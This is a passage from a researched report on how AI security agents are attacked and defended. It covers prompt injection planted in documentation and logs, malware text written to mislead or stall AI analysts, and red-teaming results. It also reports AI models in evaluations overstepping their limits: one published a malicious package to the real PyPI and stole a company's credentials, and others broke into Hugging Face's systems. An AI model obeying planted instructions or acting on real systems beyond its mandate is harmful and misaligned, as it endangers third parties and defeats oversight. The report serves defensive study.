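The researchers developed the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. They say they repeated it "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate. They stopped once the hidden program ran and did not try to break out of a sandbox or move to other machines.

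Friendly Fire falls outside the scope of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies for reporting security flaws, but AI Now informed both companies and offered to help them reproduce it. Neither had replied to ITPro by the time it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*. Anthropic had issued three patches in six months for attacks that used Claude Code's configuration files. Ordinary documentation is harder to restrict than those files because an agent has to read it to understand a project.

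### An assistant that copied code to an outside account

Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, deceived an AI assistant during a paid test of a client's defences. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes the case, from Mandiant's 2026 reporting on AI risk. The assistant managed the client's code repositories and the automated system that tests and releases its software. The testers convinced the assistant that this was an authorised security test and gave it access to an outside GitHub account they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories to that account.

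The company allowed the assistant to connect only to approved sites, but GitHub was one of them. The restriction applied to the whole site rather than to individual accounts, so it could not distinguish a normal transfer from a theft. Help Net Security does not name the model or report how many attempts the testers needed. The case is still useful because it involved a client's own assistant and permissions, whereas Tenet and AI Now arranged their own test conditions.

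### Whether agents belong in critical systems

In its summary of the Friendly Fire research, AI Now advises organisations not to use AI agents in sensitive areas such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It published this advice a month after a White House executive order promoted AI for defence.

AI Now's argument starts from the limitation discussed in the theory section, that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. It adds that a defensive agent needs the same access that makes an attack possible, because it has to read untrusted code to find flaws and often has to run commands to test them. In AI Now's view, better training cannot solve this, and the usual safeguards of sandboxing and human approval fail too. Researchers recently found two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox, and people who approve hundreds of routine requests stop examining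 them closely.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, another technology vendor, agrees about the models but not about the conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he argues that the danger comes from a common but flawed setup in which a single process receives untrusted data, can run commands and has access to sensitive systems, protected only by a safety classifier. An organisation can separate these powers and control what the agent does while it runs.

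The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether controls outside the model can make up for its weakness. Friendly Fire cannot settle this because it tested the attack on an agent that approved its own commands, not on a read-only agent or one whose commands a trained reviewer had to approve.

AI Now recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data if its output informs security-critical decisions. Taken literally, this would also rule out a read-only assistant that summarises alerts for an analyst, even though it cannot run a hidden program. The triage experiments give good reasons to distrust the assistant's verdicts, but a wrong verdict is a different danger from a compromised machine, and a smaller one.

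A fair comparison would also include the harm that agents prevent, for example by catching attacks among the alerts that SOCs now leave uninvestigated. AI Now argues that the need for AI defence is unclear because AI companies have not substantiated their claims about AI-assisted attacks. That argument weakened in May 2026, when Google's threat intelligence group disclosed what it called the first publicly confirmed case of criminals planning to use an AI-developed exploit for an unknown flaw. One case does not show how common such attacks are, and it does not make a vulnerable agent safe.

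AI Now's caution about systems such as power grids is persuasive when an agent could act without approval, because one mistake might be dangerous and hard to reverse. The case against an agent that only reads copies of logs is much weaker.

### Which controls would have stopped the attacks

The disagreement is about four controls. Least privilege gives an agent only the access its task requires. Isolation runs it on a separate, preferably disposable, machine. Network limits restrict where it can connect, and human approval makes it wait for a person's consent before it acts. The table shows the likely effect of each control when used alone, based on the steps in each attack.

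| Control | Ghostjacking through Cloudflare | Ghostjacking through Datadog or Sentry | Friendly Fire | Mandiant's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Stops the change if the agent can only read | Stops the code if the agent cannot run commands | Stops the program if the agent cannot run commands | Stops the copying if the agent cannot write to outside accounts |
| Isolation | Little effect | Limits what the code can steal | Limits what the program can reach | Little effect |
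| Network limits | Little effect | Stop the download and the data leak | Program runs but may be unable to send data out | Failed, because GitHub was an approved site |
| Human approval | Works if the reviewer checks the new address | Works if the reviewer recognises the danger | Works only if the reviewer distrusts the security check | Works if the reviewer notices the outside account |

Least privilege is the only control that would have stopped the harmful action in all four cases without relying on a person's judgement. It also prevents more useful work than any of the other controls. If an agent cannot change DNS records, an engineer has to make the repair, and if it cannot run code, it can't confirm that a suspected flaw is real. In Mandiant's test, the restriction would probably have prevented less useful work, since an assistant that manages internal repositories rarely needs to write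 to strangers' accounts.

Cloudflare's experience shows why organisations relax this control. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain in *WriteGuard* that the company's internal MCP servers all began as read-only. Staff soon wanted agents that could also act, so Cloudflare built a system that assigns each tool to one of four risk levels. An agent may comment on a proposed code change, but a person has to merge it into the main code because merging usually triggers a release. WriteGuard blocks a forbidden action before it runs and records the attempt. Cloudflare does not present WriteGuard as a response to Tenet.

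A similar block on DNS changes would have stopped the Cloudflare version of Ghostjacking. The block would need to be specific to DNS changes, but a rule for a tool that can make many kinds of change has to allow them all or block them all. WriteGuard also checks only actions that go through MCP, so it would not check a program that an agent starts directly on its own machine, as in Friendly Fire.

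Isolation is a better defence against Friendly Fire. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* recommends opening unfamiliar code in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. The hidden program would still run, but it would find little to steal, and the organisation could delete the environment afterwards. This takes some preparation and may prevent the agent from testing how the code works with the company's other systems. An attacker might also escape through a flaw in the isolation software. Friendly Fire did not attempt such an escape, so it would need at least one more step to succeed against an isolated agent.

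Isolating an agent's machine does little to prevent harm to other systems. For example, Cloudflare's settings are stored on Cloudflare's systems, so an agent with the credentials and a connection can still change them even if its own machine is otherwise completely isolated.

Tenet recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default, and says that this alone would stop the attacker's download and the theft of data. This applies to the Datadog and Sentry attacks, in which the agent fetched a malicious package. In the Cloudflare attack, however, the agent connected only to a service it needed for its work. Staff must also add each new service an agent legitimately uses to the list of allowed connections. Network limits can have flaws as well. Tenet found one in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application that let a malicious document send data past its network restrictions, and Anthropic fixed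 it before the DEF CON talk.

The time human approval takes depends on how many commands a person has to review. If an investigation takes 40 commands and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes 20 minutes, almost half the 45-minute median for a thorough investigation in Kohgadai's survey. If only two of the commands change anything and the reviewer checks only those, approval takes one minute, but the organisation then has to make sure that the other 38 are harmless. In Friendly Fire, the agent would have described the dangerous command as a security check.

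Reviewers also need information that does not come from the agent. An engineer can check a proposed DNS address against the company's own list of servers and reject it if it isn't listed. In Friendly Fire, the request would have looked like a routine test from the project's documentation, and the reviewer would have had to examine the program itself to see that it wasn't. AI Now supports its doubts about human approval with earlier research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. Its own experiment did not test human reviewers, so it does not show how many would have approved the command.

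Datadog Security Labs found that settings in a project can make Claude Code or Codex execute code after the user marks the project as trusted but before the agent asks the user to approve any command, so approval can come too late to prevent an attack. Running the agent on a disposable machine would still limit the damage.

The controls are therefore most useful together. One agent could read untrusted material on an isolated machine with no power to act, and a separate program could carry out a short list of permitted actions. The Sentry demonstration shows the main risk of this design, which is that the attacker's instructions can reach a second agent through any free text the first agent passes to it. Limiting the first agent to fixed answers such as "benign" or "needs review" stops it from passing on a command, though it can still pass on a wrong verdict.

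Cloudflare (2026) describes a service for its customers that follows part of this approach. Ordinary software collects the evidence for each alert, AI agents analyse it, and human analysts receive the agents' recommendations. An attacker who misleads the agents would still need an analyst to accept a bad recommendation.

### What a proof of concept establishes

A proof of concept shows that an attack is possible under stated conditions. One success disproves a claim that a safeguard always works, so Friendly Fire establishes that the classifiers in auto-mode and auto-review can approve a malicious program. Because the attack worked on four models from two companies, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

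It does not show how often attackers would succeed against the organisations that use these products. For a given attack, the share of targeted organisations that an attacker would compromise is roughly

e × r × s × (1 − c)

where e is the share whose agents have the access the attack needs, r is the chance that such an agent reads the planted text, s is the chance that it then tries to act on the text, and c is the chance that another control stops the action. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

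Tenet's nine-in-ten result is an estimate of s for one agent, one model and one setup. The share of targets an attacker would compromise also depends on what share of organisations have a suitable agent, what share of those agents read the text, and what share of attempted actions other controls stop. If those shares are 5%, 20% and 50%, the attacker would compromise 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.5% of the targets. If they are 50%, 80% and 10%, the attacker would compromise about 32%.

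Tenet's count of 48 organisations doesn't give e, because it is unclear how many organisations Tenet checked, and Tenet found only that the setups of those 48 might be vulnerable. The researchers also chose the texts and conditions themselves, and had no reason to report attacks that failed. Even s can change quickly, since AI companies often update their models and agents, and the same agent can respond differently to the same text.

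An organisation can estimate s and c for its own agents by planting a harmless test and repeating it many times. AI Now's public copy of Friendly Fire makes this easier because it replaces the malicious program with a benign one. If the benign program runs, the organisation's controls did not stop that step, and the organisation can then check whether the program could have reached credentials or sent data out.

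## Attacks and incidents observed in the field

In the demonstrations against coding agents, researchers chose the target, the planted text and the agent's permissions. Reports from the field show what attackers try without that control. By October 2026, these reports had established that malware authors write text for AI analysts, but they rarely showed whether the text had worked. The clearest case of harm to a security tool came from an AI model that was being tested.

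### The Cylance bypass of 2019

Cylance PROTECT, a BlackBerry product, used machine learning to recognise malicious files on customers' computers. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, announced a way to make it accept almost any malware. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they had studied how the product turns a file into features. It relied heavily on text strings and was strongly biased towards one video game. Adding selected strings from the game to the end of a malicious file changed the file's score enough to avoid detection. This worked for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

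SC Media attributes the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had put some of the game's files on a list of approved programs, perhaps to spare analysts false alarms.

Copying material from harmless programs rarely worked in Canale's experiments. Skylight's researchers did better because they first worked out which strings made the product more likely to classify a program as harmless. Other attackers could then have reused those strings without understanding the model.

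Cylance disputed the name "universal bypass". According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, Cylance also reported a 50% success rate for the bypass in its own tests, while others had reported roughly 85%. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. At 50%, an attacker with a copy of the product would have to alter about two malicious programs on average to find one that passed, and could do so in private.

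Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, pointed out that Skylight had published without telling Cylance first. The researchers did withhold the game's name to give Cylance a chance to fix the problem, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Seven weeks later, Skylight Cyber updated *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) to name the game as Rocket League, release the strings and report that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

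Researchers demonstrated this method, but that does not show that criminals used it. The demonstration still mattered more than a bypass of a laboratory model, because customers relied on the product and every user of an affected version had the same weakness.

### Malware with a message for AI analysts

The strings from the game changed a classifier's score. Once analysts began giving suspicious programs to language models, malware authors could also try to influence the analysis with sentences.

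Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt to evade AI malware detection. In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. The program, which its author had apparently named Skynet, contained an order to disregard earlier instructions and report no malware. When the researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, neither model followed the order, and both continued their analysis.

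Skynet looked like a prototype. It set up resources that it never used and printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point could only speculate about why the author included the order. The order's failure in testing is consistent with the triage experiments, in which direct orders rarely worked, but two models are too few to show that every analysis tool would have ignored it.

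In November 2025 Google listed FRUITSHELL, a malicious program that lets an attacker run commands on a victim's computer and contains prompts meant to get past security systems that use language models. Google marked it as "observed in operations", so attackers had used it against real targets. That label does not mean the prompts had any effect.

### The fake error messages in macOS.Gaslight

A more elaborate example appeared in June 2026. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from the security company SentinelOne's research group, SentinelLABS, describes a Mac program that can steal browser data and a copy of the user's password store, and gives its operator remote control.

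The researchers found that the program contained a 3.5-kilobyte block of text with 38 fake "system" messages. Some report an expired access token, insufficient memory, a full disk or repeated failures. Others warn of security flaws that do not exist. The surrounding text imitates the markers an AI analysis tool might use to separate a suspicious file from the tool's instructions, so a model could mistake the messages for reports from the tool it is running in.

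SentinelLABS infers that the author wanted an AI tool to abandon its analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. This seems reasonable because the messages have no other obvious purpose, but the author has not explained them.

Unlike Skynet, Gaslight does not depend on the model obeying an order to call the file harmless. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in a file might still accept a false report that its session is failing. The nearest laboratory comparison is the forged structure in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, which corrupted summaries much more often than classifications. Those forgeries imitated a finished verdict instead of a failing session, so we cannot use the results to estimate how often Gaslight's messages would work.

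SentinelLABS relies on separate evidence to attribute the program, with "high confidence", to a group of malware aligned with North Korea. Apple's built-in malware scanner detects the program with a rule from a family called BONZAI, which SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity. A related file matches a second Apple rule that SentinelLABS links to the same country. The attribution therefore depends on resemblances between programs and on SentinelLABS's earlier attributions. An error in either would not affect the finding that the file contains the 38 messages.

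SentinelLABS documents no success against a real AI tool. Its researchers examined the file without running it and report no test in which a language model read the messages. VirusTotal's static engines still had not detected the program a month after its upload, but the planted text was not the reason. It targets language models, and a conventional engine has no analysis session that a fake error could interrupt.

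### Text written to make a scanner refuse

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers have begun to exploit those refusals. The security company ESET found an example in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script was designed to install another malicious program, and its author had added a comment asking for guidance on building a nuclear weapon.

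A comment has no effect when a script runs, but a scanner's language model reads it along with the code and may refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious part. ESET calls this technique GuardBreaker. Unlike the Skynet prototype, it was used in a real attack, though ESET does not report that any scanner refused to analyze the file.

The criminal group TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, has used similar text in attacks on open-source software. It spreads malware through the public registries where developers download packages. Mandiant responded to incidents linked to the group in March 2026 and found that the group's techniques included prompt injection against AI coding assistants and against security scanners that use language models, according to Help Net Security. The report does not include a success rate or the name of any scanner that failed.

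Google published more detail on 8 September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), some of the group's files contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, "likely intended" to make scanners refuse the file. SecurityBrief adds that the group put this text in the comments of JavaScript loaders, small programs that start the main malware.

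TeamPCP's attacks did a lot of damage, but this does not show that the planted text helped. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) describes another method that may explain some of the group's success. The group's malware steals the tokens that a project's automated systems use to publish software, which lets TeamPCP release infected versions that pass automated trust checks. An infected package can also spread because nobody scans it.

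Google expects other attackers to copy TeamPCP, partly because the group's malware is now openly available. Copying makes it harder to identify who is responsible for an attack. SC Media reports that Socket, a company that checks open-source packages, found 37 malicious files across 19 packages for biology research. The malware, called Hades, follows the same pattern as TeamPCP's, but someone else could have reused the code.

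Hades also contained a fake header that seemed designed to confuse AI analysis. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an assessment that such text can cause refusals or confusion in weak systems, while ordinary detection rules and checks on a program's behaviour still work. The trick is therefore most dangerous to organisations that rely on a language model alone.

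The harm from a refusal depends on how the rest of the system handles it. Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 packages a day and gives no verdict on 20 of them, because the model refused or the analysis failed. If the system treats "no verdict" as "no malware found", an attacker can get malware through by provoking a refusal. If the system holds those 20 packages for a second tool or a person to check, the refusal only delays the decision.

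An attacker could also upload thousands of harmless files with the same kind of text and overload the people who examine held files. A simple search for known phrases would remove many of these files, as long as the attacker keeps reusing the same phrases. The text is a reason for suspicion because few ordinary programs contain a request for help with a nuclear weapon. Some legitimate files do, such as test data for AI safety filters, and a scanner that blocked every match would block those too.

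ESET recommends further checks whenever a model produces no output, and advises against letting a single language model decide that code is safe. These precautions also help against attacks that don't try to persuade the model. In one package ESET mentions, the main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window.

File size may be the more serious problem. In Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception*, a controlled study of how well AI models find malicious code, the detection rate fell to 12–18% for files over three megabytes, regardless of the comments in them. The malicious lines were either outside the text the model could process or hard to pick out among the harmless code. An attacker may therefore gain more from hiding a few malicious lines in a large software library than from inventing system errors.

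### The scanner that installed a malicious package

In 2026, an AI model stole a security company's credentials through the company's malware scanner. The main source is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026.

Anthropic was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could attack a fictional company in an environment built by the evaluation firm Irregular. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the company's files, the model found instructions for new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software.

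The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. During installation, the hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had prepared. The model then used the credentials to enter more of the company's systems.

The model had not chosen this company as a target. According to Anthropic, the model treated the registry and the automated scanners that began installing the package as part of the simulation in its reasoning. Earlier in the run, it had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then reasoned that the environment must be staged.

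The incident is evidence that when a scanner installs or runs the code it examines, that code can use whatever the scanner can reach. This problem is older than AI scanners, but they share it. Anthropic does not say whether this scanner used AI, and no planted text influenced it, so the incident is not evidence that a language model misjudged the package.

Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. If the scanner had run each package on a disposable machine with no credentials, there would have been little for the code to steal. Friendly Fire exploited a similar weakness in a controlled demonstration, but this attack continued into a real company's systems.

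PyPI's automated security systems removed the package, which limited its spread, but 15 systems had already run it. Anthropic describes credentials being stolen from only one of them. It does not say how many of the other 14 were scanners or whether isolation protected them.

Anthropic found the incident by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. The review uncovered unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the access. Anthropic does not say whether the security company was one of the two. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the date of the package incident is also undisclosed but was no earlier than April, so the access may have gone unreported for almost four months.

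This account comes from Anthropic, whose model did the damage and which has an interest in concluding that the main cause was operational. The basic facts are credible because they reflect badly on the company. Anthropic also said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which would have access to all the transcripts.

### How Hugging Face used AI against an intruder

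Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure prompted Anthropic's review and provides the best public example of language models helping defenders during a serious intrusion. It says that an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, then collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of machines over a weekend.

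Hugging Face recognised that an autonomous AI system was carrying out the attack but did not know whose it was. According to the security software company Elastic, OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models had carried it out during an evaluation.

The system that first detected the intrusion included a language model that Hugging Face uses to triage its telemetry. The connections between several signals revealed the compromise. The same general approach worked best in Canale's simulations, where several linked events were often more informative than a single one.

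Hugging Face then gave AI agents the full record of the attacker's actions, more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from activity meant to distract the defenders. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, which is plausible. A person who spent 30 seconds on each event would need about 142 hours, or nearly 18 working days, though a team could divide the work and skip routine entries.

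AI did not stop the intrusion early. According to Elastic, the attacker moved through the systems from roughly 9 to 13 July, long enough to take credentials and reach internal datasets. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that part of the delay was in getting a warning to a person, which a more accurate model would not have fixed. The disclosure gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether the triage system is generally good or only did well on this occasion.

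Hugging Face first sent the evidence from its investigation to commercial models that run on their providers' computers. The evidence included real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running the model internally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

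The attacker in GuardBreaker added forbidden text to provoke a refusal, but at Hugging Face the ordinary evidence of an attack was enough to cause one. An investigator's model can therefore refuse to continue just when the evidence becomes serious, even if the attacker never planned it.

Hugging Face completed the analysis with another model, so a *Fortune* headline (Forlini, 2026) overstated the result when it said that the guardrails had "stymied" the defence. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost by switching models. An organisation without suitable hardware, or without staff who could set up a large model quickly, would probably have lost more time.

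Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check, before an incident, a model they can run themselves. It says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A self-hosted model avoids the provider's block, but it can still make mistakes or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the logs, so the organisation has to test it for both.

### Why published cases cannot give a failure rate

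Only attacks that someone notices can be reported. Attacks on triage are especially hard to notice, because a successful one closes the alert that would have led a person to look. If a fake system error makes an AI tool abandon a file, and the system records no findings for it, the organisation may never learn that anything went wrong. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had completely missed the intrusions into their systems.

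Researchers probably find the more obvious planted texts. A request for nuclear weapons advice in a script, or 38 fake errors in a row, looks strange to anyone who opens the file. A cover story about planned maintenance looks like an ordinary log entry, and it worked better than direct orders in the triage experiments. None of the malware cases above used such a cover story, but that is only weak evidence that attackers are not using them.

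Public reports also leave out most failed attacks. When a scanner ignores a planted instruction and blocks the file, most organisations have no reason to publish the event. Check Point reported a failed attack because the technique was new, but once a technique is familiar, another failed attempt would not get an article. Companies that sell security products also choose which cases to publish, and an unusual attack attracts more attention than a routine block.

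These gaps pull the apparent success rate in opposite directions. Unnoticed successes make AI tools look safer than they are, and unpublished failures make them look more vulnerable. The number of published successes is roughly

N × s × d × u

where N is the number of AI tools that read a planted text, s is the share it misleads, d is the share of those successes that somebody discovers, and u is the share of discovered successes that somebody publishes. Suppose 1,000 tools read the text. If it misleads 20% of them, defenders discover 5% of the successes and publish 10% of those, the result is one published case out of 200 successes. If the text misleads only one tool in 1,000 and that organisation discovers and reports it, the result is also one published case.

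Even N is unknown in the cases above. Google describes TeamPCP's attacks as large-scale, but the published accounts do not give the number of AI scanners that read the group's files. Check Point and SentinelLABS each analysed a file that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, and neither could say how many organisations had received it. Anthropic reports that 15 systems ran the malicious package, but not how many scanners examined it safely.

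The operator of a scanning service could supply much of the missing data without exposing its customers by publishing how many files its model read, how many ended without a verdict, and how many of the files it passed later proved malicious. The last figure would be too low, because it would leave out malware that nobody found.

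## Continuous adversarial testing and what it can show

An organisation can attack its own AI security agent and count the failures to find out how often attackers would fool the agent, which it cannot learn from published incidents. It has to keep testing because each result applies only to the version of the agent tested and to attacks like the ones tried.

### One test cycle

A SOC might use an agent that sorts alerts, closes the harmless ones and can cut a machine off from the network. The testers first state the harm they want to prevent in a form that software can check, such as "the agent closes an alert about a real attack" or "the agent isolates a machine that nobody attacked". The software should check the alert queue and the network rather than the agent's own summary, which was wrong in the Ghostjacking demonstration.

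Some harms, such as a misleading summary, are hard to check automatically, so testers often ask a language model to judge them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that an attack can also fool the judge, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

The testers then decide what the attacker can write, what the attacker sees after each attempt and how many attempts to allow. Someone who sends web requests controls the browser text and sees only whether the site blocks the requests. A dishonest employee can also write the reason for an emergency access request. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules OpenAI sets for its automated attacker, which may change one tool response or a few ordinary files, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. Software rejects attacks that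 break the rules, because an automated attacker would otherwise learn to win by changing things no real attacker could reach.

Test attacks should go through the whole pipeline, from the logging system to the response. Suppose the detector finds 80% of them, triage keeps 90% of those, and analysts confirm 95% of the attacks they receive. A test of triage alone would give 90%, but the SOC as a whole catches only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%.

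The testers count missed attacks and unauthorised actions separately. They also run harmless cases, because an agent that sends every alert to an analyst would never close an alert about a real attack, but it would be useless. A fix that stops ten attacks but adds 200 false alarms a day may put the SOC over its limit on false alarms.

Where possible, the repair should remove a permission the agent does not need, because training the model on the text of a successful attack may stop only similar texts. The testers then rerun all the old attacks and add new ones that the people who made the repair have not seen. A repair can pass the old attacks just by blocking their exact text, as Sentry's filter did with the text in Tenet's test. The testers add any new attack that succeeds to the old set for the next cycle.

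### Changes that should trigger a new cycle

| Change | Why earlier results may no longer apply | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new model may resist old attacks but accept others | All old attacks and a search for new ones |
| Prompt | New wording can change which evidence the agent trusts | Cover stories, planted instructions and ordinary alerts |
| Tool | The agent reads new text or can take new actions | Text planted in the tool's output |
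| Permission | The same mistake can do more damage | Unauthorised use of the new permission |
| Data source | Outsiders may control some of the new fields | Text planted in each of those fields |
| Observed attack | The existing tests may not include it | The attack and variations on it |

An upgrade to a more capable model needs testing too. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack. A supplier may also update a hosted model without the customer changing anything, so a SOC that cannot keep the model at one version should run a small set of tests on a schedule.

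### What each kind of test can find

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Old weaknesses that return after a change | Attacks designed for the current defences |
| Human red team | New ideas and unexpected routes into a system | Failures that appear only after thousands of attempts |
| Automated attacker | Wordings that work after many small changes | Routes that its designers did not let it try |
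| Simulated intrusion | Attacks that raise no alert, slow handovers and failed responses | Most variations of each step, because one exercise takes a long time |

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed how misleading fixed tests can be. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Against each one they used whichever method seemed most promising: gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites the best attempts so far, or human attackers. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

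Two of the defences change only the prompt. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Pandey and Bhujang's experiment tested defences only against fixed texts, so this gap is a reason for caution about those defences.

A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from planted text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with it. The successful texts told the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarising.

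Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, for some filters, access to the filter's confidence score. Their results show that an attacker can break these defences, but not how many real attackers would make the effort. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the search.

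Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report a larger competition run by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules, for instance by leaking private data. The agents were built on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Indirect prompt injection worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

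Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With one attack per setting, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, and most did so in nearly all settings after about ten attacks each. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the replay is better evidence of how well attacks transfer than of how quickly an attacker would invent one.

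*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition with stricter rules. Attackers usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without any sign of it appearing in the agent's reply. Over three weeks, 464 people targeted 13 models in about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 of them succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

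About 3.4% of indirect injection attempts succeeded in the first competition and about 3.2% in the second, a year later. The earlier figure of 27.1% is a share of sessions, which apparently could contain several attempts, so comparing it with the later figure of a few per cent would wrongly suggest a large fall. The per-attempt rates do not measure progress either, because the models, settings and rules differed.

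A low attack success rate per attempt can also hide many weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results, averaging about 320 attempts per scenario. A SOC should therefore report how many kinds of attack ever succeed as well as the average success rate.

The competition also showed that attacks that worked on a strong model make a better fixed test set than attacks that worked on a weak one, which reveal little about a strong model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, the attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus.

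By July 2026, automated attackers seemed to have overtaken human ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from Gray Swan's arena, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own copy of the arena. If the human results came from the competition, people also had less time to attack GPT-5.1, because it joined only in the second wave. This is good evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

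*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of human testing in the arena up to August 2026 and a public contest with prizes for attacks on the versions of agents that customers use.

### Whether repeated testing makes agents harder to attack

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a full test cycle for the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes a text, a simulator shows what the agent would do with it, and the attacker uses the agent's actions and private reasoning to improve the next version. In one demonstration, the attacker planted instructions in an email. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

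OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like these, released it to all Atlas users and used the attack records to improve its monitoring. It did not report how often attacks succeeded before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped.

In later work on GPT-Red, OpenAI trains the attacker and several defending models together. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack that works, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. An early version of the attacker discovered texts that imitate the target model's reasoning. These worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained with GPT-Red's help. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary abilities did not suffer.

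GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. However, a direct injection comes from the user, while a SOC agent mostly has to resist text planted in logs and files. For indirect injection, OpenAI says only that the model scores above 97% on several of its tests. The test with GPT-Red used new settings, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is far from solved. OpenAI made all these measurements itself, and they concern its models, so they do not show how much safer Atlas became.

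Outsiders have done more to check Google DeepMind's work on Gemini. In May 2025, Shi and colleagues described how the company continuously ran a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini and used the results to train Gemini 2.5. They concluded that such training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but is not enough by itself.

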